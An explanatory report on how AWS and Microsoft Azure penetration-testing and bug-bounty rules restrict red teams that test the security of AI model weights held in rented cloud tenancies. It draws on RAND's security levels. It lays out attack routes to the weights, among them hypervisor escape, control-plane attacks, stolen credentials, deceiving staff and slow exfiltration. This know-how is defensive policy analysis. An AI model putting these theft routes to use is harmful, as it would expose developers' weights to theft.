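# Cloud penetration-testing rules and the infrastructure that hosts AI model weights

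## Where model weights sit in a rented cloud, and what a penetration test is

Cloud penetration-testing rules are the terms on which a cloud provider lets other people attack its systems to find weaknesses. They matter for AI security because several leading AI developers train and run their models on computers that belong to Amazon, Microsoft, Google or a smaller host. The developer rents a tenancy, meaning the accounts, virtual machines, storage and settings that it controls, and can hire people to attack it. Everything beneath the tenancy belongs to the provider, and testers need the provider's permission to attack it, but a foreign intelligence service trying to steal model weights is not limited by these rules.

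Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what a model has learned. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why they deserve special protection. Training takes computing power, data and engineering, and anyone who copies the weights gets the result without supplying any of these. A thief needs only computers and the model's architecture to run the stolen model, and it may be possible to infer the architecture from the weights. The developer's usage limits and monitoring no longer apply to the stolen copy.

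### From the training run to the live service

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. No single accelerator (a specialised chip on which models run, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU) has enough memory to hold that, so the training software splits the weights across many of them. The training job periodically saves a complete copy, called a checkpoint, to the provider's storage service, so that a hardware failure does not wipe out weeks of work. The finished weights go into the same kind of storage. To serve the model to users, the developer copies the weights to data centres in several regions, where each group of serving machines loads them into accelerator memory and keeps them there.

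There are many copies of a model's weights, and a thief gains as much from a forgotten copy as from the original. RAND lists five settings where weights need protection: training, research on trained models, use inside the company, public access through a programming interface, and copies that other organisations run on their own premises. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, adds that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' laptops, though developers will probably confine them to data centres in time.

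The size of the weights helps the defender a little, because large files take longer to steal. Copying two terabytes out over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours, which gives the defender a chance to notice. RAND's stricter benchmarks include hardware that caps how fast data can leave, although the experts it consulted disagreed heatedly about whether such caps work.

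Encryption protects the weights on disk and in transit. In the usual arrangement one key encrypts the file, and a second key, which stays inside the provider's key-management service, encrypts the first. A serving machine presents a credential, the key service checks it against the customer's permissions and unlocks the file key, and the machine decrypts the weights into memory. A thief who pulls a drive out of a rack gets gibberish. A thief who holds the serving machine's credential gets the model. And once in memory the weights ordinarily lie there unencrypted, because the chip has to multiply with them. (Confidential computing, a form of hardware protection that shields data from the host's own software during processing, addresses that last gap.)

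### The layers beneath the tenancy

Cloud providers divide security work with their customers under what they call shared responsibility. Under the *Shared Responsibility Model* of Amazon Web Services (AWS), AWS secures everything from the buildings up to the host operating system and virtualisation layer. A customer that rents a virtual machine looks after the operating system inside it, the applications and the firewall settings. AWS takes on more of the work for more fully managed services. For Amazon S3, a storage service where a developer might well keep its checkpoints, AWS also runs the operating system and the platform, and the customer manages only its data, encryption options and access permissions. Microsoft and Google publish similar divisions of responsibility.

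The division of responsibility here covers who does the work, but not who may check it. AWS customers fully inherit the physical controls, and AWS offers them its compliance documentation as evidence that it is doing its part.

The hypervisor runs directly beneath a virtual machine. It is the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones and keeps them apart. An attacker who broke out of one virtual machine and took over the hypervisor could read the memory of the others on that host, including decrypted weights, file keys and login credentials. Developers often rent large accelerator servers whole, so no other customer shares the machine, but the provider's management software still runs beneath or alongside the developer's own.

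The control plane is a more valuable target than a single host. It consists of the provider's services that create machines, attach storage, check identities and issue credentials for every customer. Without breaking into a host, someone who controlled it could issue themselves a valid credential for the developer's tenancy, or attach a copy of the developer's disks to their own machine, and the key service would treat the request as legitimate. Providers divide their control planes by region and by service, so one flaw would not necessarily expose everything.

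Firmware is the code built into processors, network cards and the small management computers that let a provider restart a server remotely. It starts before the operating system, which mostly cannot inspect it. Malicious firmware can therefore survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system and, on some components, read memory directly. An attacker might install it at the factory, in transit, or while renting the same machine earlier.

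Someone inside a data centre can remove drives, plug in a device or tamper with a server. How much this achieves depends on encryption and how quickly guards respond. Provider staff can be more useful to an attacker than physical access, since some hold accounts that can reach hosts or customer settings. RAND's list of attack routes includes bribery, extortion, deception and placing a candidate in a job.

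### Who rents from whom in late 2026

Anthropic's hosting is unusually well documented because the company published a prospectus for its share offering in October 2026. Its three main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), and it also rents Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic must spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by May 2033. The minimum for Google was about $114.5 billion in the first filing and $121.3 billion in an amended one, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

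Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity, and it can end any of the three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. A provider's refusal to admit a red team would presumably not count as a serious breach, so a developer in that position has little power to threaten to switch providers. By contrast, either side can cancel the SpaceX contracts on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027.

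Anthropic also rents computing power from lesser-known companies. 每经网's *Anthropic披露巨额算力采购承诺* (2026), a Chinese business-news item on the prospectus, lists agreements with Nscale (up to about $44.6 billion, to 2033) and Lambda (about $41.3 billion, to 2034). In August Anthropic added a six-year deal with Volta, a newly launched cloud company (Stanciuc, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*, 2026). A weakness at any one host that holds a copy of the weights could expose them, and Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's testing rules do not cover these companies.

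Anthropic has also begun a programme called Anthropic Direct, which Forlini describes as essentially setting up its own data centres. But Anthropic will lease the computing capacity at these sites from partners instead of the big cloud companies. The partners will secure the land, power and facilities and manage the sites.

OpenAI also rents computing capacity, having shifted from building its own, according to *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing* (Hsiao, 2026). By August it had leased a ten-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). In November TensorWave, a smaller cloud company, agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD-based capacity over six years, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026). Microsoft's exclusive licence to OpenAI's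 models ended earlier in the year, and all three big American clouds have offered the models since October, according to *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (Slashdot, 2026). If each cloud serves the models from its own machines, each holds a copy of the weights.

Google trains its Gemini models in data centres it runs, and Meta and SpaceX also run their own. A company that both develops and hosts a model can order a test of nearly every layer without asking anyone.

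### Penetration tests and permission

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a defined set of systems to find weaknesses. The client and testers first agree on rules of engagement, which set written limits on what the testers may attack, by what means and how far. The testers then map the systems, look for flaws, exploit them as far as the rules allow, and report what they found and how to fix it. A red team instead imitates a particular attacker with a particular goal, such as copying the weights, and can ignore flaws that do not help it reach that goal. It will send a forged email or talk its way past a receptionist if its rules permit.

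Authorisation separates a penetration test from a crime. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, and lets some victims sue for their losses. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, authorisation depends on whether the person had consent from someone entitled to control access to the data or program. An AI developer can give that consent for its own tenancy but not for Amazon's hypervisor. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but the policy does not authorise access or stop a company from suing.

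The customer's contract with the cloud provider is a second constraint. The provider can suspend the account of a customer who breaks its terms of use, which may be worse than a lawsuit for a developer serving millions of users. The terms can also permit testing. When a provider publishes a policy stating which tests customers may run, it gives standing consent to those tests, and a hired team has to stay within the policy's exact wording.

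Testers have gone to jail because they got consent from the wrong party. In September 2019, police in Adel, Iowa, arrested two employees of the security firm Coalfire inside the Dallas County courthouse at night. Iowa's state court administration had hired them to test the security of its courthouses, and they carried a letter to prove it. But the county owned the building, and the sheriff believed the state had no right to authorise a break-in there. Prosecutors charged both men with burglary, reduced the charge to trespass, and dropped the case the following January. A red team that entered a cloud data centre with only the AI developer's letter would be in much the same position.

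### RAND's attackers and security levels

How much of this matters depends on the attacker. RAND sorts hacking operations into five categories by capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5, by what a system needs to withstand each category. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Testing that RAND's benchmark adds |
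|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or opportunistic efforts | Mandatory external reviews; a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the developer's own insiders | Continual penetration tests, including of buildings; an elite, well-funded outside red team with access to designs and code |
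| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can each run over 100 a year | Trial thefts of the weights; red-teaming of physical security; experience of dealing with intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | The handful of top-priority operations by the most capable states | An active search for flaws that nobody has yet discovered |

RAND's requirements for cloud hosting get stricter as the security levels rise. At SL1, the physical-security entry is simply the use of cloud providers' data centres, and RAND notes that organisations gain a good deal of protection just by moving to a modern platform. That is surely right for a small company, whose own server room would be less secure. By SL3, the supply chain has to be as secure as the developer itself, and testing extends to facilities. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts general-purpose hardware or assurances about software at the most critical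 points, and warns that data centres may need a different set-up. At the higher levels, a developer that rents should therefore be testing buildings and hardware it has no right to test.

The levels are based on expert judgement from about thirty interviews, and RAND presents them as a starting point, not a compliance standard. The experts agreed strongly on SL1 and SL2 but less on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and a first draft of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since appeared.

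### Six routes to the weights

Suppose an AI developer that rents infrastructure from a major cloud provider hires a red team with the sole goal of stealing its model weights. The team considers six approaches.

| Move | Who can authorise it | What success could give the team |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the developer's own machines | The developer | Staff passwords and login sessions, perhaps a stray copy of the weights |
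| Use the developer's cloud accounts to reach stored weights | The developer, within the provider's terms | The files, readable if the account may also use the keys |
| Break out of a virtual machine into the hypervisor | The provider | The memory of other machines on that host |
| Attack the control plane | The provider | Credentials, disks and key permissions, potentially in many tenancies |
| Deceive provider staff | The provider | Whatever the employee's account can reach |
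| Enter a data centre | The provider, and any separate owner of the building | Drives, ports and the hardware itself |

Using the developer's accounts can come close to attacking the cloud provider. If the team steals an engineer's password and downloads a checkpoint, it has used the provider's storage service as designed, and the fault lies in the developer's permissions. If it finds a bug in the storage service that opens the same file without a password, it has attacked the provider. The team may not be able to tell which it is doing until quite late in the test.

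A test confined to the developer's machines and accounts is still worth paying for. Stolen passwords and careless settings are common ways in, and RAND ranks them first among the things to fix. But RAND also warns that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. A state's operators will try all six moves and keep whichever works, while the developer learns about only two of them when the hired team fails to break in.

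### Four meanings of "untestable"

Calling the provider's layers "untestable" can mean four different things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

A contract or published policy can bar the customer from testing the layer while leaving the provider free to test it as much as it likes. A separate rule, that nobody may test the layer without permission, is just the ordinary law of computer misuse and trespass. It also applies to the developer's own laptops, and it allows any amount of testing if the owner grants permission.

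Outsiders can rarely prove that nobody has tested the layer, because a private test leaves no public trace, but one documented test is enough to refute the claim. Somebody may also have tested the layer and kept the results from the developer who rents the cloud. The developer then has to rely on the provider's word, or an auditor's summary, for how a state-level attack would go.

The remedies also differ. A developer whose contract denies it access can negotiate for it, and one that cannot see existing results can ask for disclosure, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement. If no test has taken place, someone has to commission one. A more permissive customer policy or more complete compliance documents would not by themselves result in a test.

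## Amazon Web Services: what customers and researchers may test

AWS publishes a penetration-testing policy for customers who want to attack the systems they rent, and a vulnerability disclosure programme for researchers who look for flaws in AWS itself. Their terms conflict on the provider layers, at least on paper, and a red team hired by an AI developer would have to read both.

### The policy for customers

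According to AWS's help site, customers need no approval to run penetration tests against or from resources in their own account. This permission covers only listed services. In March 2022, the list in AWS's *Penetration Testing* policy had eight entries, including EC2 instances (rented virtual machines), the RDS and Aurora databases, and Lambda, which runs short programs on demand. The list has probably grown since, because the copy in *Requirements for Conducting Performance Testing within AWS*, a support note from the IT company SK C&C, also includes Fargate, a service for running containers. Neither list includes the S3 storage service or the service that manages encryption keys, but a red team that uses a stolen login to download a checkpoint from S3 is only using S3, not testing it.

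Within the listed services, testers can choose their own tools, scan for open ports, inject malformed data and exploit the flaws they find, even crashing a running program if the exploit requires it. The main prohibition is on denial of service, meaning floods of traffic that knock a system offline. AWS's *DDoS Simulation Testing* terms allow simulated floods only if a pre-approved partner company runs them. The customer is liable for any damage to AWS or to other customers. Under the 2022 policy, the customer also had to report any flaw in AWS's own services within 24 hours of finishing the test.

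A red-team exercise needs more paperwork. AWS classes red-teaming, simulated phishing and malware testing as "other simulated events", for which the customer submits a form describing the plan, the risks and the desired outcomes. Under the 2022 policy, AWS also asked for dates, accounts, assets and a phone number, and promised a human reply within two business days. A team hired to steal weights from the developer's own tenancy should therefore get AWS's agreement first, even if it never touches anything that belongs to AWS. The team loses some surprise because somebody at AWS will know about the test in advance, although the developer's own security staff need not.

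The ban on testing AWS itself goes back at least to March 2019 and still applies. In 2022 AWS told customers in a single sentence that they could not assess AWS infrastructure or AWS services. The help page now says in one sentence that customers may not assess infrastructure "that isn't on your AWS account", and in a second that they may not assess "AWS services themselves". The second sentence would bar a developer that rents a whole physical server from testing the hypervisor, even if the developer argued that the server is on its account, because the hypervisor is part of the EC2 service.

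AWS justifies at least one such ban by the risk of damage. Its *Load and penetration / security testing policies for Connect Customer* covers a contact-centre service that is not on the permitted list. AWS does not support customer penetration tests of this service, says it has a rigorous testing routine of its own, and refers customers with security requirements to their account team. Customers therefore have to rely on AWS's statement that the service is tested.

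### The safe harbor for researchers

The terms in AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* look much more generous. AWS treats good-faith security research as authorized and promises not to sue researchers or report them to the authorities. If somebody else sues, AWS promises to make the researcher's good faith known. This safe harbor also covers bypassing technical protections on the applications in scope. AWS says these terms override any other applicable terms that conflict with them.

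The customer policy forbids assessments of AWS services, while the disclosure programme authorises good-faith research into them. On a plain reading of the conflict clause, the disclosure programme takes precedence. But AWS also requires good-faith researchers to follow any other relevant agreements they have with it, and almost anyone who studies AWS from the inside has opened an account and accepted the customer terms. Read strictly, that requirement would remove the protection before the conflict clause could apply. AWS probably doesn't intend this, since the programme would then protect hardly anyone who reports a flaw in EC2. Still, a security firm would take a legal risk by relying on that assumption, and AWS strongly encourages researchers to discuss their planned methods with it before they start.

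The programme excludes physical attacks on AWS's employees, offices and data centres, and any attempt to deceive its staff, contractors or suppliers. It also excludes denial of service, malware, and attacks on other customers' systems. A researcher who does any of these permanently loses access to the programme. In a 2025 version of the terms on HackerOne, the platform that receives the reports, AWS forbade much the same acts "unless explicitly pre-authorized", which left it room to agree to them privately.

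AWS also does not accept vulnerabilities that a researcher obtained by compromising a customer's or an employee's account. This exclusion is especially awkward for red teams, which often begin by stealing a password. Suppose a red team phishes one of the developer's engineers, logs in to the developer's tenancy, and from there finds a flaw in AWS's identity service. The team found the flaw through a compromised customer account, even though the customer had agreed to the compromise. AWS might well accept the report anyway, but the exclusion as written contains no exception.

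Researchers may do only what is necessary to demonstrate a flaw. If they come across any user data, which for AWS includes proprietary information, they must stop and report it immediately. Otherwise, they must report a potential security concern within 72 hours of identifying it.

These rules sensibly protect other customers, but they prevent researchers from realistically imitating a state attack. A researcher who escapes from a virtual machine into the hypervisor has to stop after showing that the escape works. A state attacker would go on to read memory, collect credentials and move to other hosts, perhaps waiting weeks between steps to avoid notice. The researcher can't learn whether AWS would have detected those later steps, because AWS hears about the flaw within three days and can start fixing it.

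### What a developer's permission covers

Under AWS's disclosure terms, a customer can authorise hired penetration testers to test only that customer's own accounts and resources. An AI developer cannot widen its red team's rights by wording its authorisation letter more broadly. AWS is Anthropic's primary cloud provider for mission-critical work, according to AWS's *Building AI defenses at scale*, but the same limit applies to Anthropic as to a small customer. If AWS decides that research was not in good faith, it may isolate resources, suspend or close accounts, take legal action or call the police.

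The developer could open a second account and ask the team to break from one into the other. Because the developer owns both, the team would not be targeting another customer's data. The test would still assess AWS's services, so the team would depend on the disclosure programme and have to stop once it had shown that it could get from one account into the other.

For the six approaches that a red team might take to the weights, AWS's public terms work out roughly as follows.

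| Move | As a customer's test | As good-faith research |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the developer's own machines | Allowed on listed services, with a form for red-team exercises | Safe harbor not needed |
| Use the developer's cloud accounts to reach stored weights | Allowed within those accounts, with the same form | Needed only if the team finds a flaw in AWS's storage or key services |
| Break out of a virtual machine into the hypervisor | Barred | Apparently protected, up to proof that the escape works |
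| Attack the control plane | Barred | Apparently protected, if the team uses its own accounts and leaves other customers alone |
| Deceive AWS staff | No permission | Excluded unless AWS agrees beforehand |
| Enter a data centre | Barred | Excluded unless AWS agrees beforehand |

AWS can give permission that its public terms withhold. University researchers in Amsterdam, for example, have carried out an authorised attack on its hypervisor.

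### The Nitro design and its outside review

AWS mostly offers customers a description of its design in place of access. The Nitro System underlies all EC2 instances launched since the beginning of 2018, and AWS (2024) divides it into three parts. Nitro cards are separate hardware devices that control the server and handle its storage and network traffic independently of the main processors. A security chip checks the software that starts the machine and blocks unauthorised changes to firmware. The Nitro hypervisor is a deliberately small program that does little more than divide up processors and memory.

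The Nitro design matters most for attacks that go through AWS's own staff. Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, contrasts it with typical commercial hypervisors, whose administrators have full access to the system. Nobody can log in to a Nitro server. AWS's operators can only send a limited set of commands, which the system authenticates and logs, and none of them gives access to customer data. According to AWSInsider (2024), AWS made the same promise for machines that run AI models, stating that no employee has any mechanism to access data that customers send to a GPU or to AWS's own Trainium and Inferentia chips.

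If Nitro works as described, a thief who bribes an AWS operator gets much less than they would at a host whose administrators have the usual access. The thief would need to find a flaw in the software or corrupt someone who can change it. Customers still have to trust the hypervisor. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), an analysis by the outside security firm Trail of Bits of the sealed compartments that AWS offers for sensitive data, assumes that the hypervisor behaves correctly.

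AWS hired the British security firm NCC Group in late 2022 to check some of these claims. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, reviewed the administrative commands, who can use them, and how AWS develops and deploys the software. They assessed seven claims. Four are that AWS employees cannot log in to a host, that no administrative command can reach customer content there, and that employees cannot access content on encrypted storage or encrypted network traffic. The other three are that administrative access always requires authorisation, that AWS always logs it, and that hosts run only tested and signed software. They concluded that the architecture fully supported all seven.

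The review was much narrower than a penetration test. Redford and Kuan interviewed senior Nitro engineers and read internal documents on an AWS system, without taking copies. They ran no practical tests and did not examine in depth how AWS had built specific components. The scope excluded the hypervisor, the Nitro cards, their firmware and software, physical security, and a general assessment of the services that control EC2. NCC Group could not vouch for the accuracy of what AWS had told it or confirm that the working system matched the design. It also gave no assurance about later changes that AWS might choose or be forced to make.

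Liguori, an AWS vice president, reports that NCC "affirmed our claims", which is accurate about the design. The review is decent evidence that AWS did not build in a way for its operators to read customers' memory. It gives a developer very little evidence about whether a skilled attacker could break out of a virtual machine, because nobody at NCC tried to. The review is also getting old. It dates from 2023, and it was the only outside assessment on the slide where AWS (2026) listed its evidence for Nitro in a conference presentation.

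AWS has since added mathematical proof. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi describes a new component of the hypervisor, available since June 2026, that controls all access to virtual machines' memory, processor state and devices. AWS's engineers proved that it keeps each virtual machine's data private and unaltered during the basic operations of starting, running and shutting down a machine. A proof covers every possible case, whereas testers can try only some, a point that Mulligan, Mure and colleagues, who worked on the proofs, make about code review and fuzzing (feeding a program large amounts of malformed input). But the proofs assume that the hardware and the compiler behave correctly, so they don't cover attacks that exploit a flaw in the processor. The component also runs only on machines with AWS's Graviton5, a general-purpose processor, so the guarantee does not automatically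 extend to the accelerator servers that hold model weights. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs.

### AWS's own testing, and what it pays

AWS does test its own services, all of which go through vulnerability scanning and a security review before launch. AWS also describes continuous checks afterwards and third-party audits. ionLake's *CSA Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire* (2023), which reproduces AWS's answers to a standard set of security questions, adds that independent security firms regularly carry out vulnerability assessments and that the findings go to AWS's leadership. Redford and Kuan report that internal red-team exercises regularly test whether AWS's staff notice suspicious use of the Nitro commands, and that the monitoring works well.

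Some teams test the layers beneath an AWS tenancy, but AI developers do not have the results. They cannot tell from these accounts whether any team has tried to get from a rented machine into the control plane or to steal a particular customer's files, or how far any attempt got.

AWS does not publicly offer money for reports of vulnerabilities in its cloud. Its HackerOne terms mention only non-monetary rewards, such as merchandise store credit. Amazon runs a separate bug bounty for its shopping sites and devices. Some researchers will report a serious hypervisor flaw for recognition or out of principle, but finding one can take months of specialist work. AWS asks people to do this work unpaid, while a hostile state would presumably pay a great deal for the same flaw.

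### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. Fortune (2026) listed AWS, Google and Microsoft among the companies that would use it for defensive work. Each can now use the model to search the private source code of its provider layers, which customers normally never see.

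AWS ran Mythos Preview on what it calls critical codebases, which already undergo continuous AI-powered security reviews. AWS reported that the model still found ways to strengthen them, with less guidance from engineers than earlier models needed. It did not give the number of flaws or name the components, so it is unclear whether the search included the Nitro hypervisor.

More is known about Microsoft. ProPublica describes a meeting in mid-May at which dozens of engineers and managers discussed the project, while the company raced to fix weaknesses that the model was finding at an unprecedented rate. CPO Magazine reports hundreds of further discoveries and record numbers of monthly patches. Microsoft has also built its own system to search for weaknesses, which combines several models. According to Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026), the system is designed to reason about code that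 includes Azure, Microsoft's identity systems and the Hyper-V hypervisor. AWS has been less specific about where it is looking for weaknesses.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after about a month, roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, and most had found hundreds each. It gives no separate figures for AWS or Google. Anthropic is withholding details of the flaws until patches are widely installed, because publishing them sooner would help attackers.

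These searches are the best public sign that providers are looking hard for flaws in software that their customers may not test. They can't show whether a guard would stop an intruder, whether an employee would fall for a forged email, or whether AWS would notice someone slowly copying out a checkpoint. Flaws also have to be verified and patched once they are found, and Anthropic reports that these steps have become the bottleneck.

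Anthropic supplied the model that its own cloud hosts are using to look for flaws in the software that hosts its weights. It knows at least how many flaws the partners have found overall. Neither Anthropic nor AWS has disclosed whether Anthropic also learns which flaws AWS found in the software Anthropic's tenancy runs on.

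## Microsoft Azure: what customers and researchers may test

Microsoft's current rules of engagement apply to customers who rent its systems, the testers they hire and independent bug hunters. The rules cover everything Microsoft owns or manages online except LinkedIn, GitHub and Activision Blizzard, which have their own procedures. Because one document covers all three groups, a red team hired by an AI developer avoids the conflict between two sets of terms that it would face at AWS. It still has to interpret some conflicts within the document, which Microsoft has rewritten at least twice since May 2024.

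### Testing without asking first

On 15 June 2017, Microsoft stopped requiring customers to get its approval before running a penetration test on Azure. Customers no longer have to notify Microsoft either. But on its page for customers in China, Azure still asks for an approval form and at least seven days' notice.

A hired team needs written authorisation from the developer, and Microsoft does not grant it on the developer's behalf. The same rules cover red-team exercises and require no extra form, so nobody at Microsoft has to know about them in advance. Microsoft may still interrupt an attack in progress, even if it is a valid test. That could spoil an expensive exercise, although the team would learn that Microsoft had noticed it.

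The team can scan machines, feed them malformed data and attack accounts inside the developer's tenancy. Microsoft bans denial-of-service attacks and refers customers to approved simulation companies if they want to test their resilience. It has also banned phishing and other deception aimed at its own employees since at least May 2024. The current rules add a ban on using Microsoft's services to phish anyone else, with no exception for clients that have agreed to it. A team that wants to trick the developer's engineers should therefore send its emails from outside Azure and Microsoft 365.

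### The ban on testing Microsoft's systems

The May 2024 version of Microsoft's *Penetration Testing Rules of Engagement* barred customers from testing other customers' assets but did not mention Microsoft's own. By April 2025, Microsoft had renamed the document *Penetration Testing and Security Research Rules of Engagement* and banned all scanning and testing of assets belonging to Microsoft or any of its customers.

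Microsoft has since removed that line. The current wording, in place by January 2026, prohibits any interaction with "data or systems that you do not own" unless the tester has explicit permission. A developer does not own Azure's hypervisor or its identity service, so on a literal reading the ban still applies.

The literal reading is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's bounty program. In December 2025, Microsoft's *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025) made critical flaws in all the company's online services eligible for a bounty, including flaws in its corporate infrastructure. Researchers can't find these flaws without testing the services. The most sensible reading is that testers may try to cross the boundary of their own tenancy from the inside, but must stop once they succeed.

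Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, last updated on 20 November 2026, give some legal protection for this. Microsoft treats research that follows its bounty terms as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and promises not to sue or report researchers for accidental or good-faith violations. But Microsoft alone decides what counts as good faith, and it gives heavy weight to whether researchers asked beforehand. A red team with an ambitious plan would therefore be wise to ask, although it would lose the surprise that the rules otherwise allow.

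The guidelines also require researchers to keep a bounty submission confidential from third parties until Microsoft has fixed the flaw. They do not specify whether a red team's own client is a third party. A developer should settle this in its contract with the testers. Otherwise, the testers might wait until Microsoft has fixed a flaw before telling the developer that it exposed the model's weights.

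### Other people's credentials

Since April 2025 Microsoft has added a ban on using, accessing or retrieving credentials that are not the tester's own, including any that have leaked publicly. Its summary for Azure customers explains that they may attack accounts within their own environment. A team may therefore steal a password from one of the developer's engineers and log in with it if the developer has agreed. But the team may not try a Microsoft engineer's password that it finds in a log file.

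Real intruders do try such passwords. In The BlueHat Podcast's *Craig Nelson on Simulating Attacks with Microsoft’s Red Team* (2024), Nelson, who leads that team, names exposed credentials among the three main causes of breaches, because they give an attacker privileged access and a way to move between systems. The state hackers who read Microsoft customers' email in 2023 used a stolen signing key. The ban protects Microsoft and its other customers from testers moving through live systems, but it also prevents outside tests from following one of the most likely routes to the weights.

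### Breaking out, then stopping

Microsoft encourages testers to try to break out of shared service containers, such as those in Azure Websites and Azure Functions, which runs short programs on demand. A container isolates one customer's code from everything else on the machine. A tester who breaks out must stop immediately and report the flaw.

Microsoft has broadened its requirement to stop. In April 2025, it applied to flaws that let a tester run commands on Microsoft's infrastructure. For example, a tester could prove that a flaw gave administrator access to a database, but could not use the database to run commands on the underlying machine. The current rules prohibit using any flaw beyond the first proof. They specifically rule out exploring internal networks or files, extracting secrets, running further code and moving to other machines.

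A team trying to reach the model weights would still have most of its work to do at that point. After escaping from a container onto the host, it might still have to find a useful credential there, use it to reach the storage service, get the key service to unlock the file, and copy out two terabytes without anyone noticing. If each of these four steps had a 90% chance of success once the previous one had worked, the escape would lead to the weights about two times in three. At 30% per step, it would do so less than once in a hundred attempts. These percentages are invented, but in both cases the team would report to the developer only that it had escaped and then stopped.

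Microsoft applies the same rules of engagement to invited hackers at Zero Day Quest, its live hacking event. Participants in the 2026 event found about 80 high-impact flaws in cloud and AI services, and Microsoft paid out $2.3 million, according to SecurityWeek. Microsoft said many of the findings could have affected other tenancies "if combined with execution or network-level vulnerabilities". The rules barred the hackers from testing this by chaining flaws together to move through Microsoft's systems.

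A developer can get around part of the problem by using trial tenancies, which Microsoft encourages testers to create for checking whether one tenancy can reach another. The developer could put a worthless file the size of its weights in one tenancy and ask the team to reach it from a second. If a single flaw connects the two, the team can demonstrate the theft without accessing anyone else's data, but if the route runs through Microsoft's internal machines, the team has to stop at the first machine.

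### The clause on model weights

The April 2025 rules banned testers from taking a model's weights or architecture, the code and data used to train it, "or other aspects of the model itself". Microsoft did not specify which model it meant. The 2024 version had no such clause, and the revision that introduced it also added Microsoft's generative AI service to the list of covered products. VentureBeat reported that Microsoft had already told users of its AI services in 2023 not to try to determine and remove model weights. Microsoft therefore probably meant the clause to protect the models behind products such as Copilot, its AI assistant.

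But the April 2025 rules covered all of Azure, and the clause had no exception for a customer's own model. On a literal reading, a red team could not copy a client's weights out of the client's own storage, even if the client had hired it to do so. Microsoft probably did not intend this, but a cautious security firm would have wanted written confirmation.

The current text mostly settles whether an AI developer may test the theft of its own weights from its own tenancy. It now lists model weights as an example of data that a tester may not take without owning it or having explicit permission. The developer owns its weights and can give permission, so the test is allowed. Microsoft had probably adopted this wording by August 2025, because it appears on the Zero Day Quest page revised that month.

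If Microsoft runs the machines that serve a developer's model, the developer owns the data but not the systems. The developer can let its red team take the weights, but it can't authorise the team to break into Microsoft's machines to get them.

### The six moves on Azure

For the six approaches that a red team might take, Microsoft's public rules work out roughly as follows.

| Move | Microsoft's position | Where the team has to stop |
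|---|---|---|
| Attack the developer's own machines | Allowed without notice | Before denial of service, or phishing through Microsoft's services |
| Use the developer's cloud accounts to reach stored weights | Allowed with the developer's written authorisation | At any credential or storage account that belongs to someone else |
| Break out of a virtual machine into the hypervisor | No express permission on live Azure, but a bounty for flaws in Hyper-V | At the first proof of an escape |
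| Attack the control plane | Encouraged between the developer's own tenancies | At the first proof that one can reach the other |
| Deceive Microsoft staff | Banned | Before starting |
| Enter a data centre | No permission, and no bounty for flaws that require a physical attack | Before starting |

### The bounty for Hyper-V

Azure runs on a version of Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor. Microsoft also supplies Hyper-V with Windows Server, so researchers can attack a copy on their own hardware without touching Azure or its customers. Since May 2017, Microsoft has paid for reports of Hyper-V flaws through a bounty aimed specifically at server hosting such as Azure.

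The largest awards are for flaws that let a virtual machine take over the hypervisor or escape to the host or to another virtual machine. A well-documented flaw with a working exploit earns $250,000. Without the exploit, the award is $200,000, $100,000 or $50,000, depending on the report's quality. Microsoft can pay more at its discretion.

Microsoft pays at most $25,000 for flaws that only leak information from the host or from another virtual machine, a modest sum given what an AI developer has to protect. On a shared machine, such a leak could be nearly as harmful as a full escape, because a thief doesn't need to control the host if the leak reveals the key to the weights file.

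The bounty excludes flaws that an attacker can exploit only if they can already run code on the host. It also assumes that the virtual machine has no network access to services on the host. It therefore covers attacks by a hostile customer but not by a corrupt administrator. A laboratory copy lacks Azure's internal network and monitoring, so researchers who escape a virtual machine there can't learn how far an intruder would get in a real data centre.

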